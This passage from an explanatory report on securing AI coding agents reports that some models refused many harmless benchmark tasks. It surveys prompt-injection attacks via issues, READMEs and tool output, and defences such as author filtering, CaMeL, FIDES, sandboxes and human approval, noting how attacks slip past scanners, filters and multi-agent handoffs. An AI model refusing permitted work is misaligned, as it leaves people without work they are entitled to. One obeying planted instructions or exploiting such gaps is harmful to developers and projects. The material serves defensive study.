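A harness could use provenance to decide whether to trust a rules file. It could load the version on the main branch, which the maintainers have accepted, and treat any version in the pull request as text to review. The project would keep its instructions, and a stranger's edits would have no authority until someone merged them. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but they say the general defence is to exclude every configuration file that comes from an untrusted branch, and they warn that the list of such files keeps growing. Gemini CLI also loads custom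 commands from files in another format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as code. A filter for Markdown files would miss both.

An issue is harder to handle because the same stranger wrote both the task and the attack, so a rule about origin can't separate them. The rule has to limit what the issue can cause. It might allow changes to the date-handling code and its tests but require a person's approval for anything else. This would stop the extra edit regardless of how the request was worded, but not a harmful change within the permitted files.

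It is even harder to decide in advance whether to trust an unfamiliar project's README, because there is no accepted version to fall back on and the developer can't say which steps are legitimate. Accurate provenance may not help either, since jqwik's real maintainer published the instruction to delete users' work. The harness can only settle beforehand where the agent will follow the README and what it will be able to reach from there. If that place holds no credentials and nothing of value, the agent can follow every step, including a harmful one, with little damage to the developer.

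## Which controls enforce a trust boundary, and what do they cost?

A rule such as "a stranger's issue may not lead to changes in the list of administrators" protects a project only if something other than the model enforces it. Ordinary software can do this by withholding some incoming text from the model, keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or limiting what the agent can do. All of these controls also block some legitimate work.

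### Filtering by author

GitHub has built an author filter into Agentic Workflows, the service that Levi attacked in GitLost. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the company's research group, GitHub Next, explains the design. When the agent requests issues or comments, a gateway removes any item below a minimum trust level before the model receives the rest.

| Level | What qualifies |
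|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted pull requests and anything on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators; trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the project has blocked, which the agent never receives |

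By default, GitHub sets the minimum at "approved" for public repositories and applies no filter to private ones. Maintainers can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label to it, and a different label excludes an item regardless of who wrote it.

The census by Nakibly and Babo gives a rough idea of what this would catch. Repository owners' own accounts posted 13 of the 43 attacks, including the 11 bait issues. GitHub's default would have withheld at least 29 of the other 30, because they came from accounts with no association with the project they attacked.

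It would also have withheld most bug reports from new users, who have no association with the project either. GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level for sorting community issues and "none" for detecting spam, provided someone reviews the output before using it. An agent that sorts strangers' issues therefore gets the least protection from this filter. Such agents were also the attackers' most common specific target.

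The filter also fails when an account posts text that someone else wrote. Examples are the release notes in Dependabot's pull requests, which GitHub trusts, and the request that the Discord game bot filed for a player. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who took over a maintainer's account would inherit the maintainer's trust level.

A maintainer who reads an issue on GitHub's website and labels it as safe also lets through any hidden text, and the issue's author can edit it after it is labeled. A team that relies on labels should remove hidden text first and require a new label after an edit.

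### Removing, marking and scanning text

Removing hidden text stops attacks that a maintainer can't see, but not visible ones. HTML comments are the most important to remove. Nakibly and Babo found README text hidden for an AI in 107 popular repositories, of which 105 used HTML comments, one used styling and one used invisible characters. Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text, because some emoji and Persian spellings need them.

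Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden content only when it comes from outsiders, so that projects keep the markers they leave for their own agents. They prefer to grant permission through a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label, rather than through a hidden comment.

A harness can also leave the text in place and mark it as untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that its origin stands out, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after that text. Both add little overhead, but their effectiveness depends on how reliably the model follows them. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text influences the model more than its label does, so marking may make an attack less likely but doesn't enforce a boundary.

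Scanners try to recognise planted instructions and block or delete them. They can stop attacks that resemble known ones, including visible ones, but false alarms can far outnumber real attacks, as they did in the GitHub census. GitHub Next adds that attackers can rephrase an instruction or split it across several fields, and that maintainers have to keep deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. A scanner is more useful if it sends a flagged bug report to a person instead of discarding it.

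### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another approach is to assume that any outside text may contain an attack and design the agent so that the text can't choose its actions. Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and can't. CaMeL, a design from 2025, implements this idea. Suppose a user asks it to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

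1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, so the planning model never reads them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
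4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, for example that private data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

A planted instruction in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a recipient or a new step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch the program takes. If the plan is to reply when a message is urgent, a stranger can trigger the reply by making the message look urgent.

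One study tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Its benchmark takes the tools from AgentDojo, an older test built around office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and divides them among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each setup. The last column of the table is for multi-CaMeL, the study's extension of CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
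|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL did so by passing from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a chat service. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never read it, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, planned accordingly and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Codex's subagent had the same weakness in the tests by He and colleagues.

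Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The receiving agent plans from the instructions alone, and its program can use the data without showing it to the planning model.

On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Developers also had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output. This would be difficult for a coding agent, since a terminal command can print almost anything.

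In these tests, CaMeL gave the strongest models little extra protection. It prevented very few attacks on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5, which had resisted them all without it. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show that it would resist an adaptive attacker. CaMeL's advantage is that its interpreter applies the same rules however an attack is worded. Whether that justifies the 13-point drop depends on how much damage a successful attack would do.

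### FIDES: tracking where data came from

CaMeL works best when the agent can plan before it reads anything. Microsoft researchers designed FIDES to let an agent decide as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

1. Software attaches a label to every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and it can list who may read it.
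2. When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label. Writing ⊔ for this combination, T ⊔ U = U. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee another, only Ben and Cy may read a text based on both.
3. If a tool's output would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores that output in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted.
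5. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy.

For an action with serious consequences, the policy might require both the choice of tool and every argument to be trusted. With ℓ(f) as the label on the choice of tool f, and ℓ(a₁) to ℓ(aₙ) as the labels on its arguments, the software permits the call only if

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T

A single untrusted part blocks the call. The policy can be looser where this would be impractical. For example, it can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

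Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off, and none with them on, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent either once it had the same checks. The policy checks therefore provided the security, and hiding text in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to them.

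Costa and colleagues emphasise that, under the same policy, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, or 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 model. A team deciding whether to adopt FIDES also needs to know how it compares with no protection. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the policy and 42% with it, while FIDES completed 50% with it. These averages weight the four groups of tasks equally. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a real team has to choose its labels without knowing where the attacks will be.

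Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these tasks by design, because reading the file made the context untrusted. A coding agent does the same thing when it sets up a project from its README. Fixing an issue is difficult too, because the agent has to read a stranger's description to decide which files to change.

One way to relax the policy is to let the planning model act on a quarantined model's answer but restrict that answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. This would help less with sorting issues, because a false "yes" may be all the attacker wants. The version the researchers tested didn't include this feature.

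GitHub's author filter is a simpler product based on the same theory. It removes untrusted items so they never affect the context. GitHub Next says the system also tracks which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet stop the agent from publishing it. The filter therefore can't prevent a leak from one repository to another like the one in GitLost.

### Keeping permissions and secrets out of reach

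A team can also let the agent read a text and limit the damage it can do if it obeys instructions planted there. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that labels issues needs to read issues and add labels, but doesn't need to push code or edit workflows. It usually doesn't need a shell either. They add that a model's verdict should never be enough on its own to open a security gate.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes how Agentic Workflows applies this principle. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. It runs the agent in an isolated container and keeps credentials in other containers. When the agent calls its model, a proxy adds the key, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing it.

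The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. It proposes changes, and after it finishes, ordinary software checks them against what the workflow's author allowed. The author might permit comments but not new issues, or at most three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and can remove web addresses.

A model then scans the proposed changes for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. If it finds a threat or the scan fails, none of the changes go through. GitHub lists false positives as a known problem. By default, the scan uses the same kind of model as the agent, so both may miss the same attacks.

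These limits stop an attacker from using the agent to steal credentials it can't reach or make changes the workflow doesn't allow, but they don't prevent harm through permitted actions. An agent that may post comments can post false ones, and GitLost leaked private files through comments. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* concludes that extra layers of defence don't make an overly broad credential harmless.

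Isolation also takes effort, because a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and project files. GitHub avoided rebuilding all of this inside the container by giving the agent a read-only view of the host machine's files and covering selected folders with empty ones. A team that builds its own sandbox has to make similar choices and keep them up to date.

### Sandboxes and outward connections

A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. OWASP suggests blocking access to stored passwords, login keys and cloud service settings. It also suggests capping the computing power an agent can use, which would limit the damage from an attack that makes the agent waste resources. Some developers may resist a sandbox because it stops the agent from using the tools and logins already on their machine.

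Limiting an agent's outbound connections makes it harder to send stolen data out. Copilot's cloud agent, for example, runs behind a firewall that lets it reach GitHub and a list of other hosts, including the main package registries. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and that it covers only programs the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the project's setup steps.

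An attacker can use any connection that a sandbox permits to leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. It recommends combining a sandbox with checks on where the data came from. Blocking all connections would prevent these leaks, but the agent could no longer download packages or look up documentation.

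Neither control corrects a biased code review, and neither do the tool limits in GitInject. A project that relies on an agent's review still needs an independent check of the code.

### Approval by a person

Requiring a person to approve each action can stop almost any harmful one, if the person recognises it. GitHub's *Application card* says that Copilot CLI, which runs on a developer's own machine, asks before it changes a file or runs a command. This is reasonable for a short task, but a long one can involve hundreds of tool calls. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless commands is likely to read the next one less carefully, or to turn on automatic approval.

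Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and they also warn that attackers can use social engineering to get an action approved. They didn't measure either effect, so it is unclear how quickly approval stops working. A team can reduce the problem by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release, or that change the agent's own permissions. The request should show what will change, since the agent's description of its work may be part of the attack.

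Models can also refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo, possibly because it recognised a test built around attacks. That count seems inconsistent with its 69% success rate on the same tasks without CaMeL, so it may come from a different setup. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, Opus 5.5 also sometimes returned nothing, even without the hidden text. Developers who see many such refusals have a reason to switch to a less cautious model or turn off a safeguard.

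### GitHub's documented defaults

Two GitHub products, Copilot's cloud agent and Agentic Workflows, show how these controls work together. GitHub documents the cloud agent's protections, and its *Security Best Practices* covers some of the protections for Agentic Workflows.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Users with write access | Pull requests from strangers' copies of a project can't, unless the project allows them |
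| What it reads | Assigned issues without their HTML comments, and no comments from people without write access | In public repositories, content at the "approved" level or above |
| Where it can write | One branch | Nowhere directly: only permitted changes go through, after checks |
| Outward connections | A firewall with a list of permitted hosts | A firewall with a list of permitted hosts |
| Final check | A person must review and merge the pull request | A model scans the proposed changes |

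The person who asked Copilot for a pull request can't approve it, so they can't use the agent to avoid another person's review. When Copilot runs automatically in response to events, it ignores those from users without write access unless the project changes that setting.

A stranger can't assign an issue to Copilot, but a maintainer can assign one that a stranger wrote, and Copilot then reads the issue's visible text. The filter for HTML comments didn't stop Guan's attack, so a team that depends on it should test it with a harmless HTML comment.

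These protections come with GitHub's products and don't cover every agent that runs on GitHub. Agentic Workflows can run Claude or Codex behind GitHub's controls, but a project that installs a vendor's own action depends on that action's settings. Google's default trigger, for example, doesn't give strangers' pull requests access to a project's secrets, while Anthropic in effect leaves the precautions to whoever installs its security review action. Before using any of these agents on public issues, a team should check who can start it, what text it receives, what credentials it holds and whether it can publish anything without approval.

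### Issue #123 with boundaries

GitHub's *Example* for maintaining a repository combines an author filter with a list of permitted changes. The same combination can protect the developer who wants an agent to fix issue #123. Suppose again that the model treats the stranger's request about administrators as part of the job.

1. The developer reads the issue, decides that the crash is real and admits the issue. The harness removes any hidden text and records that a stranger wrote the rest.
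2. An agent that can't write anything and has no secrets reads the issue and the code. It returns a list of files that it expects to change: the date-handling code, its tests and the list of administrators.
3. The developer removes the list of administrators. For the next run, the harness allows changes only to the two remaining files.
4. A second run starts on a new branch, in a sandbox with no credentials or outward connections. The model fixes the crash and also tries to edit the list of administrators. The harness rejects that edit and tells the developer.
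5. The tests run in the sandbox. Ordinary software confirms that only the permitted files have changed, and a separate component that holds the GitHub token opens a draft pull request.
6. Another developer reviews the changes and merges them.

The developer now has a list of three files to check, which is easier than spotting one stray edit in a long set of changes. If the developer misses the problem, the reviewer may still catch it. Once the developer removes the file from the list, no wording in the issue can make the harness accept the edit.

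A harmful change to the date-handling code could still get through. For example, an attacker might write an issue requesting that the program read every two-digit year as a future one, which would make some expired accounts appear valid. The harness would allow the edit, and the agent might write tests that treat the wrong result as correct. Only a reviewer who understands what the dates are for is likely to notice.

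The process also takes longer because it needs an additional run and a decision from the developer, and the work has to stop if the fix turns out to require another file. For a small correction, this may take more time than the agent saves. A team could skip the first run when a maintainer wrote the issue, but should keep the sandbox and the limits on credentials, since the agent may also read text from elsewhere.

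### Controls for OWASP's six inputs

The right settings depend on the project, but the table gives a starting point for each input. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from known attacks and controls. The other entries follow GitHub's documentation or recommendations from OWASP or from Nakibly and Babo.

| Input | Entry rule | Permissions while reading it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue bodies and pull request descriptions | Admit trusted authors and items that a maintainer has labelled; remove outsiders' hidden text | To sort issues: read and label, with no secrets. To fix one: write only to approved files* | Visible instructions that fit the task* |
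| Pull request comments and review feedback | Withhold comments from people without write access | Push to one branch, but not merge | A compromised maintainer's account |
| READMEs and documentation | Treat as untrusted; for the project's own files, use the merged version | A sandbox without the developer's credentials, and no automatic acceptance for unfamiliar projects | Harmful code that the developer later takes out of the sandbox* |
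| Error traces and logs | Pass on only the part about the failure, without users' text where possible* | Edit code in a sandbox; ask before running a command that the log suggests* | A false diagnosis that leads to a harmful fix* |
| Changelogs and release notes | Treat as the package maintainers' words, even when a trusted bot posts them* | Read and advise, but not approve the upgrade* | A misleading account of the changes, or malicious code in the package* |
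| Fetched web pages | Allow only sites that the task needs* | Limited outward connections; no secrets* | Bad advice, or a leak through a permitted site* |
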